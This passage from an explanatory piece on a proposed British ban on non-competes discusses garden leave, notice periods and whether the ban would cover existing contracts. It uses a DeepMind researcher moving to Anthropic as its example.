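A company that asks for too long a non-compete risks getting nothing, because a judge can't shorten it. But a judge who thinks a period of garden leave is too long can enforce part of it. If Google sought nine months of garden leave and the judge thought five was enough, Google could still get five. A ban on non-competes could therefore push employers towards garden leave, where they mostly wouldn't be penalised for asking for too long.

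A ban would also change the legal arguments about garden leave, though it is hard to predict in whose favour. At present judges look at the whole period of restraint. The Employment Lawyers Association warns that an employer that does not deduct garden leave from the non-compete can lose the non-compete if the combined period is unreasonable. A ban would remove that risk. A researcher could argue that Parliament had decided people should be free to join competitors, and that nine months of enforced idleness defeated the ban's purpose. Google could reply that Parliament knew about garden leave and chose not to restrict it. Google's argument would look stronger if ministers debated long notice periods and then left them out of the bill.

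Many people on full pay would serve the notice without challenging it in court, and a judge would have less reason to sympathise with them than with someone without an income.

The government could close the gap by limiting notice as well, as the founders asked. But notice also protects employees, who keep their income for months if the company dismisses them. Limiting only the notice that employees have to give would preserve that protection. Alternatively, the government could limit the whole waiting time, from resignation to the first day at a competitor. A total limit of six months would apply whether Google called the time notice, garden leave or a non-compete, and nobody would have to argue about set-off.

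### Contracts that people have already signed

Burnham did not say whether the law would apply to existing contracts. Hawaii's ban covered only new contracts, while the American federal rule that never took effect would also have cancelled existing ones.

Whether a change in the law covers existing contracts could matter as much as the choice between a limit and a ban. If a British ban covered only new contracts, most of DeepMind's current London staff would keep their non-competes until they left or signed something new, which can take years. The recruitment consultant in the leading Supreme Court case signed her clause in 2003 and was in court over it in 2017. Google could also write nine months' notice into every new recruit's contract, in which case both new and existing staff would still wait nine months despite the ban.

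A ban that covered existing contracts would have a much quicker effect, because an employer can't normally lengthen someone's notice without their agreement. Our researcher's wait would fall from nine months to three on the day the law took effect. Google could offer a pay rise or a promotion in return for longer notice, and many people would accept, but anyone already considering a move to Anthropic would have a strong reason to refuse. Resignations might rise sharply for a few months. Some researchers might also delay resigning while the bill went through Parliament, to avoid the restriction.

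Employers have an incentive to lengthen their non-competes before the law changes. Mishcon de Reya reported in August that financial firms were already doing this while they waited for the government to decide. If the law spared existing contracts, those clauses could remain in force for a decade after the change. Promotions would need their own rule, because a researcher who signs new terms on becoming a team leader might or might not count as having a new contract. The law would also need a rule for people partway through a restriction when it took effect. A researcher two months into a six-month non-compete could be free to join Anthropic immediately, or could have to wait the remaining four months while colleagues who resigned later started new jobs first.
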